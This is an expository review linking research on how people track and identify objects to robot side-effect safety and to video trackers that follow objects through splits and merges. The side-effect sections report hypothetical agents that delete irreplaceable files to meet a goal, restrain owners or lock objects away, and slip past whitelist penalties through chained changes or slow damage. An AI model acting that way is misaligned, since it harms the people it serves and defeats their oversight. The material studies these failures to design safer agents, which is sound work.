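In *Attentive Tracking of Objects Versus Substances*, vanMarle and Scholl asked adults to keep track of four of eight identical moving items. The adults did this easily when the items moved as discrete objects, but not when they "poured" from place to place, even at the same speeds and along the same paths. Pouring items were hard to track because they stretch and contract, so they have no clear location while they move. Loss of cohesion alone did not explain the difficulty, since adults could manage the same task with loose collections and with objects that changed shape.

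Tracking pouring items is harder than tracking objects, but not impossible. In *Universal ontology*, Cacchione, Indino and colleagues (2014) gave a similar task to 48 adults and 48 children, half of them Japanese speakers and half Swiss German speakers. Adults tracked five items out of ten and scored 78.5% for objects and 68.4% for pouring items. Following one item and guessing the rest would give 60%. Children tracked three out of six and scored 90.1% and 76.3%, against 66.7% for the same strategy. German grammar marks the difference between countable things and stuff in a way that Japanese grammar does not, but the gap between objects and pouring items did not differ reliably between speakers of the two languages.

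This is a reason to doubt that someone who says "move the water" has particular portions of water in mind. Few people could tell by watching whether a robot had moved those portions or others. They may still care which water it moves, for instance if the water is a laboratory sample.

Wording also affects whether people count objects or judge their total amount. In *Quantity judgments and individuation*, Barner and Snedeker asked people whether one large portion or three tiny ones was "more". People chose the large portion of mustard but the three tiny shoes. They also went by number for "furniture", although it has no plural. For words that can be either count or mass nouns, such as "string" and "stone", people compared number when the word was used as a count noun and total amount when it was used as a mass noun. These judgements concern quantity rather than identity, but they suggest that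 a robot told to bring "the stones" should count them, while one told to bring "the stone" for a wall might do better to weigh it.

### Purpose and things that split in two

In *Folk Teleology and Split Entity Identity*, Zeng and Rips tested how much an object's purpose or function (its "teleology") matters when people judge whether a piece of it is still the original. In the first experiment, 58 college students read about 48 things that each split into two pieces, with drawings of the shapes before and after. In one story, a man uses a tube for pole jumping and leaves it in the yard. The next morning he finds two smaller tubes nearby, only one of which can be used for pole jumping. The students rated how likely each piece was to be the original, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). The instructions stressed that this meant being the very same thing, not merely resembling it.

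The experiment independently varied whether each piece kept the original object's function and whether that function depended on the object's structure (a pole has to be long) or its material (a candle burns, soap cleans). The analysis controlled for the original's shape, whether the pieces were the same size, and how similar each piece looked to the original.

Pieces that kept the function got higher ratings, as Zeng and Rips had predicted, but they did not expect this to matter much more when the function depended on material. They suspected that students were thinking of a candle partly as wax. A piece of pole that can't be used for jumping may just be too short, but if a piece of candle won't burn, the wax seems to have changed.

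A second experiment tested this idea with 32 students, two of whom Zeng and Rips excluded. For each thing, the students first chose between two sentences containing a made-up noun, which differed like "there was a rope in the garden" and "there was rope in the garden". They chose the object wording, the one with "a", 64% of the time. They also judged whether each function depended on structure or material, and agreed with the experimenters' classification on 81% of the items. The main results matched those of the first experiment, with larger effects.

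The table combines the reported coefficients and assumes that each factor was coded as 0 or 1. This assumption fits the crossing pattern that Zeng and Rips describe. Each figure is the difference, in points on the five-point scale, from a piece that lost a material-based function.

| Piece | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Lost a material-based function | 0 | 0 |
| Lost a structure-based function | +0.38 | +0.65 |
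| Kept a structure-based function | +0.79 | +1.39 |
| Kept a material-based function | +0.97 | +1.65 |

Whether students saw the original as an object or as stuff accounted for only about 28% of the effect of function type in the second experiment. Zeng and Rips measured this perception without manipulating it, so something else could have influenced both answers. Every original was also a regular geometric shape, which may have encouraged students to see them as objects.

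Few students rated any piece as very unlikely to be the original, even if it had lost its function. Zeng and Rips also cite earlier work in which a fair number of people said that both pieces were the original. Strictly speaking, they can't both be, for the same reason as with the amoeba. But someone who gives both pieces a 4 may only be unsure which one is the original, and a rating scale can't distinguish that from believing that both are. The analysis also didn't test whether a piece gets a lower rating when it has a strong rival, as Nozick's closest-continuer theory would predict.

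### Does purpose matter in itself?

Zeng and Rips describe several earlier experiments suggesting that people judge sameness by purpose. Rose gave people a version of the ship of Theseus puzzle, and they tended to identify the original as whichever object, repaired or reassembled, still served its original function. People are also more inclined to say that a thing survives a change for the better, so Rose and colleagues later tested whether purpose or improvement explained the judgements. Across four studies, purpose did and improvement did not. The strongest version of this view is that a thing's purpose is part of its essence.

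The rival view is that people judge sameness by tracing causes. Rips, Blok and Newman proposed in 2006 that people look for the later thing with the closest causal connection to the original, provided the connection is close enough. *Sortal concepts and causal continuity* (2007) defended the sortal view in reply. Rips and Hespos (2015) developed the causal idea into the hypothesis that people think of objects as shaped from matter by physical forces. Rips has since argued that people may stop considering a thing's purpose once they know about the forces that hold it together and make it work.

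Some evidence suggests that people use purpose as a clue to hidden changes. Zeng and Rips describe follow-up experiments by Neufeld and by Joo and Yousif about a bee that behaves like a spider. People tended to say it was a spider, but many were less sure after learning that its insides, such as its DNA, had not changed. These experiments concern what kind of animal it is, though, and an individual might change kind without becoming a different individual. Defenders of purpose can also cite work by Kelemen and colleagues, in which children, and adults under time pressure, preferred purpose-based explanations to physical ones.

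The splitting experiments give the causal view some support. If purpose mattered purely in its own right, losing it should matter about equally whether the function came from shape or from material, but the effect was more than twice as large for material. A defender of the purpose view could reply that a broken pole is still *for* jumping even though nobody can jump with it, and that the experiments varied only what the pieces could do. The distinction is fair, and these data can't settle the matter. The clue explanation seems more likely, and Zeng and Rips favour it too.

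### Reading an instruction

Both pieces in the splitting stories came from the original object, so the results support a robot using purpose to choose between pieces of the old vase, but not replacing it with a new vase that holds flowers equally well. The effects are also shifts in average ratings among students aged 18 to 22, which don't measure how many owners would accept a given piece.

Within those limits, an object's purpose is a sensible guide. If a candle breaks and only one piece will burn, a robot told to bring the candle should bring that piece. The 300 g and 200 g pieces of the torn dough will both still make bread, so the object's purpose is no reason to leave the smaller one behind. The robot probably wouldn't need to go back for a 2 g smear, though.

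People are more likely to disagree when both pieces work, when neither does, or when the owner's plans matter. Zeng and Rips report that Dink and Rips asked people whether a computer still existed after someone had taken it apart. People were more likely to say yes if the owner intended to put it back together. By the same reasoning, a stack of boards may still be "the table" to someone who is moving house but firewood to someone who has bought a new table, and a robot can't tell which by inspecting the boards.

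## The broken vase and what "intact" means

The standard example in research on *side effects* (changes to the world that a task did not call for) is a robot that breaks a vase while doing something else. An owner might try to prevent this by telling the robot to "keep the vase intact". That clearly rules out smashing the vase, but it is less clear whether a vase with a chip, a hairline crack or a careful repair still counts as intact.

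### From deleted files to a broken vase

The problem predates the vase example. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) describes a software agent whose user tells it to bring disk use below 90%. The agent succeeds by deleting irreplaceable documents that have no backup. The paper proposes two kinds of standing rule to prevent this. Let *W*₀ be the state of the world when the agent receives the order and *W*ₙ the state when it finishes.

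- **dont-disturb(*C*)**: if *C* is true of something in *W*₀, it must stay true of that thing after every action.
- **restore(*C*)**: if *C* is true of something in *W*₀, it must be true of that thing in *W*ₙ, unless the order itself requires otherwise.

A dont-disturb rule overrides the user's order, and the order overrides a restore rule. An agent must therefore refuse to free disk space if the only way is to delete protected documents, but it should carry out an order even if it has to leave a file uncompressed. Neither rule makes the agent responsible for existing problems, so it doesn't have to lock a private file that everyone could already read.

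The rule for documents requires each one to be either a file or on backup tape. Deleting a document makes it stop being a file, so the agent must first copy it to tape or drop the deletion from its plan. The tape copy solves the problem because it does everything the original does, but the owner of a vase may not accept a copy as a replacement.

For a vase, *C* might be "in one piece". Under dont-disturb, the robot must never break the vase. Under restore, the robot may break the vase if it puts it back together by the end, but someone then has to decide whether a glued vase counts as "in one piece".

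Weld and Etzioni assume that the agent knows everything relevant about the initial state, that only the agent changes the world, and that every action has a predictable result. They also leave open what to do about things that a task has to use up, such as the eggs in an omelette. The agent could try to break as few eggs as possible, but finding the plan that breaks the fewest may require examining every plan.

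The vase example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), in which a robot earns reward only for moving a box. Its designers could subtract reward for knocking over the vase, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list every such harm. A reward that covers only one aspect of a room leaves out the rest, so the robot may do a great deal of damage for a tiny gain.

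One response is to penalise change in general. But if the penalty is the distance between the present state and the initial one, the robot has a reason to resist every change, including changes people make. It is better to compare the present state with what would have happened if the robot had stood still, but suddenly standing still is hardly passive for a robot carrying a heavy box. Amodei and colleagues add that any such measure may depend heavily on the model's representation of the world, since a spinning fan, for example, can count as constant or as constantly changing.

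Turning a vase by 90 degrees moves most of its atoms by centimetres, while a hairline crack moves them by a fraction of a millimetre. A measure that adds up how far each particle has moved would therefore treat turning the vase as far worse than cracking it. Penalising a robot's influence over its surroundings can also backfire, because the robot could reduce its influence by destroying the vase now, which removes its option to break the vase later.

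Amodei and colleagues suggested an experiment in which an agent moves a block through a different arrangement of vases each time, to see whether it can learn to avoid them without anyone telling it to. Later test environments kept the idea but simplified the damage. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) replaced the vase with a box. The agent's shortest route pushes the box to where it gets stuck, while a longer route leaves it possible to push the box back. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) penalizes the agent for touching or moving vases, so "intact" there means roughly "left alone". One of its standard tasks applies both penalties by default, according to its *FreeGeom* documentation page.

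The research institute Ai2 runs a household simulator in which objects can break. Ai2's *Object State Changes* shows that each breakable object has a yes-or-no label, "isBroken", and that a broken object stays broken until the whole scene resets. A hard enough collision breaks an object automatically, and the threshold varies by object. A smashed vase is still one vase with a changed label, whereas slicing destroys the original object and puts several new ones in its place, as Ai2's *Actionable Properties* explains. Because nobody can mend anything in this simulator, an agent trained there has no way to learn the difference between a don't-disturb rule and a restore rule about breakage.

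### Five meanings of "intact"

Outside a simulator, there is no label to consult. At least five conditions could stand in for one:

- The vase is one connected piece.
- Its shape is within a tolerance, say with no part of the surface more than 1 mm from where it should be.
- It has lost none of its original material.
- It still holds water.
- It is worth no less to its owner than before.

The table applies each condition to a glass vase after five kinds of mishap. The chip is 3 mm deep. "Recast" means someone has melted the vase and poured the glass into a mould of the original.

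| What happened | One connected piece | Shape within 1 mm | No material lost | Holds water | Worth no less to owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hairline crack | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the crack doesn't leak | Depends on the owner |
| Chipped rim | Yes, apart from the chip | No | No | Yes, up to the chip | Depends on the owner |
| Shattered and reglued | Only if glue counts | Only if the pieces line up | Only if every fragment goes back | Only if the joints are watertight | Depends on the owner |
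| Melted and recast | Yes | Yes, if the mould is accurate | Yes, if all the glass goes in | Yes | Probably not, if it was an heirloom |
| Identical replacement | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Probably not, if it was an heirloom |

A robot with the right instruments can measure the first two conditions, but someone has to set the tolerance. With a tolerance of 5 mm instead of 1 mm, the chipped vase passes. Weighing the vase isn't enough to check for lost material, because an identical replacement weighs the same as the original. The robot also needs a record of where the glass came from.

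It is easy to test whether a vase holds water, but only a person can say whether it needs to, and how much it must hold for how long. A slow leak may be fine for an evening but ruin a table over a weekend. How much the owner values the vase can't be measured from the vase itself. A robot could look up a market price, but that is a poor guide to what a grandmother's vase is worth to her grandchild.

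The replacement passes three of the five tests because those tests check only the condition of whatever vase is on the shelf. In the notation used for the torn dough, they specify the condition *c* but omit *F*, which determines what counts as the original vase. A robot that tracks the original along an unbroken path would detect the swap if it never lost sight of the vase.

It also matters when the conditions must hold. If a robot has to satisfy the first three together only at the end of its task, it is allowed to melt the vase and recast it. If it has to satisfy them at every moment, as under a don't-disturb rule, recasting fails because molten glass has the wrong shape. Of the five mishaps, only the hairline crack meets this stricter requirement.

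### The Portland Vase

The most famous reglued vase is the Portland Vase, a Roman vessel of dark blue glass with figures carved into a white outer layer. *The Portland Vase* (Smith, 1992) recounts its history from the point of view of a conservator who took it apart and rebuilt it.

On 7 February 1845, a young man who gave his name as William Lloyd smashed the vase and its showcase in the British Museum. The museum craftsman John Doubleday had the vase back on display by September, but he couldn't find places for 37 of the smaller fragments. In 1948 another restorer, J. H. W. Axtell, rebuilt the vase and fitted three of them. By 1987 Axtell's glue had turned yellow-brown, and the vase gave a dull thud when tapped, a sign that some pieces had come loose and only their neighbours were keeping them in place. The vase still looked whole, but by a strict standard it was no longer one connected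 piece.

Smith and Nigel Williams began a third restoration in 1988, which required taking the vase apart. One newspaper headline read "Museum to smash Roman vase". A don't-disturb rule that required keeping the vase in one piece would have forbidden the work meant to save it. A restore rule would have allowed the work, as long as a vase glued back together counts as restored.

The conservators had about 180 pieces. When they rebuilt the neck, the fragments wouldn't fit, and they discovered that an earlier restorer had filed down some of the edges instead of correcting a misalignment. They could no longer restore the original shape and keep the glass edges touching, so they chose the shape and filled the gaps between some of the pieces with resin. They placed all but 11 of the tiny leftover chips, but some of the glass had turned to dust in 1845, so the vase could never pass the test for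 lost material.

One of the carved figures had lost its nose. The conservators modelled a new one from a plaster cast that James Tassie had made of the vase in the eighteenth century, before any major breakage. In that detail, the cast was closer to the unbroken vase than the damaged vase was.

The conservators had no obvious standard to compare their work with. The Portland Vase had lost its original base in antiquity, when someone trimmed the broken lower edge and attached a disc cut from a different piece of glass, so it was damaged long before Lloyd broke it. Anyone telling a robot to keep the vase intact would need to specify whether that means as it was first made, as it was in 1844 or as it is now.

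Price is also an odd test of whether the vase is intact. The Dowager Duchess of Portland paid 1,800 guineas in the 1780s for the vase and four lesser pieces. Time's *Good Glue*, reporting on Axtell's restoration, put the value of the broken and mended vase at over $100,000. It was therefore "worth no less than before", but mainly because prices and the vase's fame had changed over more than 150 years. A fairer comparison would be with its value if Lloyd had not broken it, which nobody can observe. Value also caused a problem at Lloyd's trial. The law on wilful damage covered only property worth up to £5, so the museum could charge him with breaking the showcase but not the vase. The law left out what mattered most, as did the robot's reward for moving a box.

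### Scoring damage by what people lose

If what matters is value to people, a robot could try to estimate that value directly. In *Epistemic Side Effects*, Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) give a robot an extra reward at the end of its task that depends on how well someone else can be expected to do afterwards. They include losses caused by that person's beliefs.

In one simulated kitchen, a robot takes utensils and dishes from two cupboards to cook a meal. A robot with an ordinary reward leaves everything in one cupboard because that is quicker. The next person looks for the dishes in their old place, doesn't find them and loses 7 points in wasted actions. With the additional reward, the robot spends 4 points' worth of effort putting everything back where it came from, even though the dishes are physically intact either way.

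A reglued vase could cause the same kind of loss. An owner who knows it leaks can use it for dried flowers, but if the robot mends it without telling anyone, the owner may fill it with water and ruin the piano. None of the first four tests would distinguish these cases, because the vase is the same in both.

The robot needs to know what people want and how they are likely to act. Klassen and colleagues wrote the possible human strategies by hand for these experiments. They suggest that a future system might learn these strategies from people's behaviour, but an owner may not show any attachment to a vase until it is broken.

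### Whitelisting

In June 2018, Turner proposed a way to avoid defining damage. Under *whitelisting*, the designer lists a few acceptable changes, and the agent receives a penalty for all others.

1. The agent divides what it observes into separate objects.
2. For each object, it keeps a probability for every class the object might belong to. It might give one object a probability of 0.9 of being a vase and 0.1 of being a pile of shards.
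3. After each action it updates these probabilities. If some probability has moved from one class to another, it pays a penalty in proportion to the amount moved.
4. Changes on the *whitelist* are exempt. The agent learns these from approved examples, such as videos of people making acceptable changes to objects.
5. The agent subtracts the penalty from its ordinary reward.

Suppose the robot knocks the vase over and the probabilities change to 0.1 for "vase" and 0.9 for "shards", so that 0.8 has moved from "vase" to "shards". If the designer has set the penalty at 10 points per unit of probability moved, the robot loses 8 points, so it does better to take a detour that loses 3. The reward doesn't have to mention vases, because breaking one is a change that the approved examples didn't contain.

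The list has a direction, so a designer can allow shards to become a vase without allowing a vase to become shards. This improves on a simple distance between states, which treats mending a vase as just as bad as breaking it. But Turner notes that if the list allows *a* to become *b* and *b* to become *c*, it in effect allows *a* to become *c*. Suppose the approved examples show one person chipping a vase in ordinary use and another throwing a chipped vase in the bin. A robot that needs the shelf space could then chip a good vase and throw it away without penalty.

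Turner argues that an incomplete whitelist leads to missed opportunities rather than unsafe behaviour, because the agent treats anything unfamiliar as forbidden. That is true only of changes that alter an object's class. Under whitelisting, "intact" means "still classified as a vase". Most classifiers would probably still label a cracked, chipped or neatly reglued vase as a vase, and would do the same for a recast one or a replacement. The robot could therefore receive almost no penalty for any of the five mishaps in the table. Adding classes such as "cracked vase" and "chipped vase" would help, but the designer would again be listing kinds of damage.

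### Measuring how unusual a change is

Turner also describes a version without fixed classes. Here the agent represents each object as a point in a *latent space*, a set of coordinates that a learning system has worked out so that similar objects lie close together. The whitelist stores the start and end points of approved changes. When an object moves from *z*₁ to *z*₂, the agent looks for the approved change that best matches:

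dissimilarity(*z*₁, *z*₂) = the smallest value, over all approved changes, of *d*(*z*₁, *z*_start) + *d*(*z*₂, *z*_end)

Here *d* is straight-line distance. A change that exactly matches an approved one has a dissimilarity of 0, and the penalty grows as the match gets worse. This could handle cracks better than classes do, since a cracked vase can be a small distance from a sound one without belonging to a different class.

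The formula can also give strange results when there are few examples. Suppose a space has two coordinates, the first for dirt and the second for damage, and the whitelist has one entry, in which a dirty vase at (1, 0) becomes a clean vase at (0, 0). A robot starts with a dirty vase.

| What the robot does | Where the vase ends up | Dissimilarity |
|---|---|---|
| Cleans it | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Cleans it but leaves a hairline crack | (0, 0.1) | 0.1 |
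| Removes half the dirt | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| Cleans it and shatters it | (0, 1) | 1 |

Removing half the dirt is penalized five times as much as cleaning the vase and cracking it. If the formula applied to unchanged objects, a vase left dirty would have a dissimilarity of 1, as high as a shattered one. A designer could fix this by exempting unchanged objects and adding examples of partial cleaning. But the approved examples would then have to cover small and unfinished changes as well as completed ones, and a real latent space has many more than two coordinates. Turner presents the approach as reasonable but needing further investigation.

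### The test in 100 grid worlds

Turner tested the version with classes in 100 randomly generated grid worlds, each no larger than 5 by 5 squares. Two agents earned reward for reaching a goal square as quickly as possible, with no explicit penalty for breaking anything. One used ordinary *Q-learning*, which estimates from trial and error how much reward each action will lead to. The other used Q-learning with a whitelist.

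To imitate an imperfect camera, the simulation gave each object's true class a probability that averaged about 0.8, with an amount of noise that Turner adjusted. The ordinary learner broke over 80 vases. With reasonable noise, the whitelisting agent completed every level without side effects. As the noise increased, it failed up to about 10 of the 100 levels, while the ordinary learner failed none.

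So the penalty can outweigh a shortcut when the agent knows what the objects are and which classes they might belong to. The simulation supplied both, but an agent in a real room would have to work them out, which is much of the difficulty. The test also doesn't show whether a whitelist learned from videos would allow enough changes for a household robot to get anything done.

### What whitelisting assumes

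Turner states three assumptions. The main one is that the agent's world breaks down into discrete objects. The agent doesn't need to recognise a forest, a tree and the tree's bark at once, and some things may not need to be treated as objects at all. Turner doubts, for instance, that a field or the sky is an object. The second assumption is that the agent's classes describe the great majority of harmful side effects, at least indirectly, and the third is that the agent keeps these classes. An agent that learns to see a tile floor as many separate tiles might no longer count removing them as a change to the floor.

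The first assumption causes trouble even for the vase. The agent calculates the penalty by comparing an object's classes before and after an action, so it must already know which later object is the same one. When the vase shatters, the penalty depends on how the agent makes that match. If it matches the vase with the largest shard, it registers a change from vase to shard. If it decides that the vase has disappeared and the shards are new objects, the rule doesn't define which change to penalise. The water from the vase, now spreading across the floor, may never have had an entry.

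A similar problem arises when the agent looks away. Turner notes that an agent without a good sense of object permanence could set something in motion, stop watching, and later mistake the result for a new object. It would never have observed a vase turning into shards, so it would receive no penalty for breaking the vase.

Slow damage can also escape the penalty. In Turner's version, the agent reduces the penalty for changes that are probably noise in its observations. If a robot weakens a shelf so that a vase bends, sags or cracks over many hours, the robot's probabilities might shift so slightly at each step that every shift looks like noise. Turner thinks a more advanced agent with reliable beliefs wouldn't need this allowance. Some damage doesn't change an object's class, whether it happens quickly or slowly. If a robot erases the owner's photographs by passing a strong magnet over a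 hard drive, the drive still looks like a hard drive.

### When the safeguard interferes with people

Turner worries most about *clinginess*. A clingy agent avoids causing certain changes and also tries to stop everyone else from causing them. If the robot receives a penalty whenever a vase becomes shards, no matter who broke it, the robot has a reason to stop the owner from throwing away an ugly vase. If the penalty is large enough, its best plan might be to lock every object in the house in a protective container before it starts work.

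The AI safety researcher Abram Demski, in a comment on Turner's post, considered this the most damaging objection, because a safeguard shouldn't be able to turn a well-behaved agent into a badly behaved one. Demski also pointed out a timing problem. If the penalty covers only the immediate effects of an action, the agent has no reason to prevent all the vases from falling over after it has finished. If the penalty covers long-term effects too, the agent may try to hold everything still, or to undo the consequences of its own success. It might cure a patient and then kill them, because a living patient will cause many changes that aren't on the list.

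Victoria Krakovna, who also works on side effects, suggested comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, and penalising only the changes that the agent caused. Then the agent wouldn't have to save a vase that was going to fall anyway. Turner agreed that this helps but doubted that it goes far enough, because people react to what a robot does. If a robot cleans the kitchen, which prompts the owner to throw a party, and a guest breaks a glass, the glass would have survived without the robot, so the robot would be penalised. Turner later gave up on measuring impact by changes to objects.

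The agent could also ask a person. Zhang, Durfee and Singh developed a method in which the designer lists the features of the world that an agent may change, and the agent can ask about a small number of others. Turner objected that someone still has to list the features and decide how they apply, for example whether a door that is slightly ajar counts as open. The objection is reasonable, but neither version of whitelisting can determine whether the owner minds a chip, and a short question may settle it.

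The general problem is more pressing for robots in cluttered rooms. Saxena, Bajcsy and Kroemer (2025) note that soft and fragile objects need different safety constraints, which makes it hard to specify constraints for every object in a scene. *Beyond the End-Effector* (2026) uses a language model, GPT-5.5, to write constraints for the objects that a robot is about to handle. The model's instructions cover fragility, spilling, contamination and "loss of task utility", so it can draw on general knowledge of what people use things for.

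In the reported experiments, though, the model could express those concerns only as limits on the direction of an object's axis and on its position. For a vase of water, that might mean keeping it upright and away from the edge of the table. A robot can check both limits continuously without deciding what "intact" means, and both make an accident less likely. But a vase that hits the tap and loses a piece of its rim may still satisfy both.

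## Following objects through splits and merges in video

Most rules for protecting a vase assume that the robot already knows which later object is the vase. In practice, a robot usually has to work this out from video, which means computing the *F* of the torn-dough example. Computer vision researchers call this tracking, and until recently their test videos rarely showed objects coming apart.

### Why trackers lose pieces

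A *mask* is the set of pixels that an object occupies in one frame of a video. A mask tracker starts with the object's mask in one frame and predicts its mask in every later frame. Much recent work builds on two trackers from Meta, SAM 2 and its successor SAM 3. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, describe how the newer one follows an object:

1. It stores the object's appearance in earlier frames where the object was clearly present.
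2. It compares each new frame with this memory and predicts three candidate masks, each with a confidence score.
3. It keeps the most confident mask and moves on to the next frame.

None of these steps can turn one tracked object into two. When a lump of dough tears, one candidate mask might cover both pieces and another only the larger piece. Choosing the first mask keeps both pieces under one label, while choosing the second leaves the smaller piece without a label.

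SAM 3 can also look for everything that matches a phrase such as "lump of dough", and it starts a new track for any match that no existing track covers. A torn-off piece may therefore get its own label. But SAM 3 doesn't record where the piece came from, so its output doesn't distinguish the piece from a lump that someone has just put on the table. If the phrase was "vase", shards may not get a new label.

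*Tracking and Understanding Object Transformations* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested SAM 2.1, an updated SAM 2, on videos of people cutting, breaking or peeling objects. The tracker missed parts of the object more than it marked other things. Over 70% of the pixels it marked belonged to the object, but it found only 54.5% of the object's pixels. Training it on similar videos raised the share it found to about 66%.

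### VOST and the rule for broken eggs

Those videos belong to VOST, short for Video Object Segmentation under Transformations. Tokmakov, Li and Gaidon (2023) built it for *Breaking the “Object” in Video Object Segmentation*, using first-person recordings of cooking and other activities. They found 10,706 clips by searching the recordings' labels for verbs of change, then rated how much the object changed in each. They excluded clips with too little change, such as folding a towel in half, and kept 713 clips averaging 21 seconds.

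Tokmakov and colleagues gave their annotators a rule for objects that split. If a region belongs to an object in the first frame, every part that comes from it keeps that object's identity. The yolk of a broken egg is therefore still labeled as the egg. The rule can't be applied when the whites of several eggs run together in a bowl, because nobody can draw a line between them. The annotators marked such regions "Ignore", and the scoring leaves them out.

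VOST's main score is the area that the predicted and true masks share, divided by the area that either covers. A second version uses only the last quarter of each video, when the object has usually changed. The best tracker of 2023 scored 36.4 out of 100 on that version, compared with 80.4 on an older dataset where objects keep roughly the same appearance.

*Advancing Complex Video Object Segmentation via Progressive Concept Construction* (2025) describes M³-VOS, a later dataset of 479 videos that covers phase changes such as melting and dissolving. The dataset's creators also built a tracker that combines memories from forward and backward passes through a video, on the assumption that objects become more disordered as they change.

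### Looking for what the tracker dropped

Overlap scores measure how much of an object a tracker still covers, but not whether the tracker has registered a split. Sun and colleagues designed TubeletGraph to find the missing pieces and record what happened. It looks for patches of the image that no track covers, because a dropped piece leaves such a patch.

1. The program divides the first frame into separate things and tracks all of them, including the one the user pointed at.
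2. In each later frame, it starts a new track for anything that existing tracks cover by less than 25%.
3. It checks whether the new thing appeared close to the original object. At least one of SAM 2's three candidate masks for the original must cover more than 30% of it.
4. It checks whether the new thing resembles the original, using a model trained to match images with captions.
5. If the new thing passes both checks, the program counts it as a piece of the original, and the language model GPT-4.1 describes the change.

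The result is a set of tracks and a *state graph*, a record of which objects split or merged into which others. When someone pulls a sheet of foil from its box, the graph should show a box turning into a box and a sheet.

The resemblance check partly fills the role that philosophers give to sortals. Sun and colleagues assume that a chrysalis can turn into a butterfly but not into a bird. The hands that pull out the foil are close to the box but aren't part of it, and this assumption helps to exclude them.

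VOST-TAS, a set of 108 annotated splits in VOST videos, was made to test the state graphs. TubeletGraph reported a change at the right time for 20.4% of the splits, and for 12.0% it also found all the resulting pieces. These figures are low partly because the program detects a split only when the tracker loses something. TubeletGraph also took about seven seconds per frame.

*Efficient Tracking and Understanding Object Transformations* (Sun and Hariharan, 2026) makes the method faster with a program called FluxGraph, which skips any frame where SAM 2's three candidate masks agree. If the masks disagree about a sizeable region that no track covers, FluxGraph looks there for new pieces and follows each one backwards in time. A real piece should end up where the original object was. In the foil video, the sheet's backward track had an average overlap of 0.76 with the box, while the overlap for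 the hands was 0.0002.

FluxGraph ran 3.3 to 10.7 times as fast as TubeletGraph and found the same 12.0% of splits. Without the backward check, FluxGraph's overlap score on VOST fell from 52.8 to 37.8. The check tests whether a new object has a continuous path back to the old one, whereas TubeletGraph relies in part on whether the two are similar in kind. The backward path seems the better test for a broken vase, since shards don't look much like a vase.

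Both programs record only what happens to the original object. If someone takes a bag out of a box and then crackers out of the bag, the programs can record the bag leaving the box but not the crackers leaving the bag.

### TIPO: proposing splits and merges

Two other methods from 2026 handle merges as well as splits. *Taking Apart and Putting Together* (Gardenal, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents TIPO, which checks every frame for changes instead of waiting for the tracker to lose something. A mask can break into unconnected patches because the object has split or because something, such as a finger, is in front of it, and TIPO is designed to distinguish between these cases.

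1. It picks a random point in each patch and asks SAM for the mask of whatever object is at that point. It does this 32 times per patch and combines the answers.
2. It lists every way of grouping the patches into objects. It also lists every way of grouping the tracked objects, in case some of them have merged. A limit of seven items keeps each list to at most 877 groupings.
3. It scores each grouping by how well the masks from step 1 fit it.
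4. If the best grouping involves a split or merge and scores at least 0.5, a multimodal model (one that accepts images as well as text) looks at the current frame and frames from one, three and five seconds earlier. TIPO accepts the change only if the model answers yes.
5. Another model names the action and the new objects, and TIPO adds them to the state graph.

For a possible split, the score multiplies together one term for each group of patches:

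score = product over groups of *inner* × (1 − *external*)

Here *inner* is the share of the group's area that each of its masks covers, on average. *External* is the share of the remaining patches that the masks also cover.

Suppose a mask has two patches, of 300 and 200 pixels. If they are two pieces of torn dough, a point in either patch should return only that patch. Treating them as two objects gives *inner* = 1 and *external* = 0 for both, so the score is 1. Treating them as one object gives 0.5, because the two masks cover 60% and 40% of the total area. If the patches are two ends of a pen with a finger across it, a point in either patch should return the whole pen.

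| What the camera shows | Score for "one object" | Score for "two objects" |
|---|---|---|
| Dough torn in two | 0.5 | 1 |
| Pen with a finger across it | 1 | 0 |

Without the *external* part, the two answers for the pen would tie at 1. When Gardenal and colleagues removed that part for splits, in a version without the multimodal judge, the main score fell from 33.4 to 18.1.

Merges work in a similar way. If a point on the lid and a point on the jar both return the whole closed jar, the lid and jar have probably become one object.

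The test videos form a benchmark called VISTA. Its 50 videos show people handling flat-pack furniture, toy vehicles and household objects, with 132 disassemblies and 124 assemblies. A program gets credit for a reported change only if three things are right:

- The numbers of objects before and after match the real change.
- The reported time falls after the previous real change and before the next one.
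- Every mask, before and after, has an overlap of more than 0.5 with the true one.

The main score, F1, combines *precision* (the share of reported changes that are correct) with *recall* (the share of real changes that the program finds). It runs from 0 to 100, and the table gives the average over videos.

| Program | All changes, SAM 2.1 | All changes, SAM 3 | Disassembly only, SAM 2.1 | Disassembly only, SAM 3 |
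|---|---|---|---|---|
| TubeletGraph | 12.5 | 3.3 | 25.6 | 4.9 |
| TIPO without the judge | 36.7 | 33.4 | 37.5 | 46.8 |
| TIPO | 44.7 | 42.5 | 39.8 | 50.2 |

TIPO leads partly because TubeletGraph can't record assemblies, which make up nearly half of VISTA. On disassembly alone, which is a fairer comparison, TIPO still leads by 14 points with SAM 2.1 and 45 with SAM 3.

TubeletGraph does worse with SAM 3 than with SAM 2.1, although SAM 3 is the better tracker. In one video, someone takes the rubber case off a Wii remote. SAM 2.1 loses track of the case, so TubeletGraph searches for it and records the change. SAM 3 keeps tracking the case, so TubeletGraph never records its removal. On its own, SAM 3 gets an overlap score of 87.9 on VISTA without recording a single split or merge, because the score pools all the masks in each frame. A high overlap score is therefore weak evidence that a program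 has counted the objects correctly.

TIPO still misses many objects, and it tends to lose small parts such as screws and toy wheels. With SAM 3, 93.4% of its tracks matched a real object in the last frame of the VISTA videos, but only 56.7% of the real objects had a matching track. A robot relying on TIPO to bring every part of a dismantled table could therefore count the task as finished while several screws were still on the floor.

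TIPO also has trouble with things that flow. In a VOST video where someone squeezes sauce onto pasta, it recorded four false splits and merges as the sauce left the jar. It can't delete such mistakes later, although it had identified the right objects by the end of this video.

### ATLAS: running the video backwards

ATLAS, introduced in *Tracking Objects Through Assembly and Decomposition* (Lam, Sun and Hariharan, 2026), detects merges by looking for splits in the reversed video. For example, a video of someone putting a lid on a jar, played backwards, shows someone taking it off.

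1. It tracks everything forwards from the first frame, starting new tracks for uncovered things as TubeletGraph does.
2. It does the same backwards from the last frame.
3. When a new track appears in the forward pass, it finds the matching track from the backward pass and follows that up to one second further into the past. If this leads to an object that the forward pass was already tracking, the new thing probably came out of that object. Otherwise it probably entered the scene from elsewhere.
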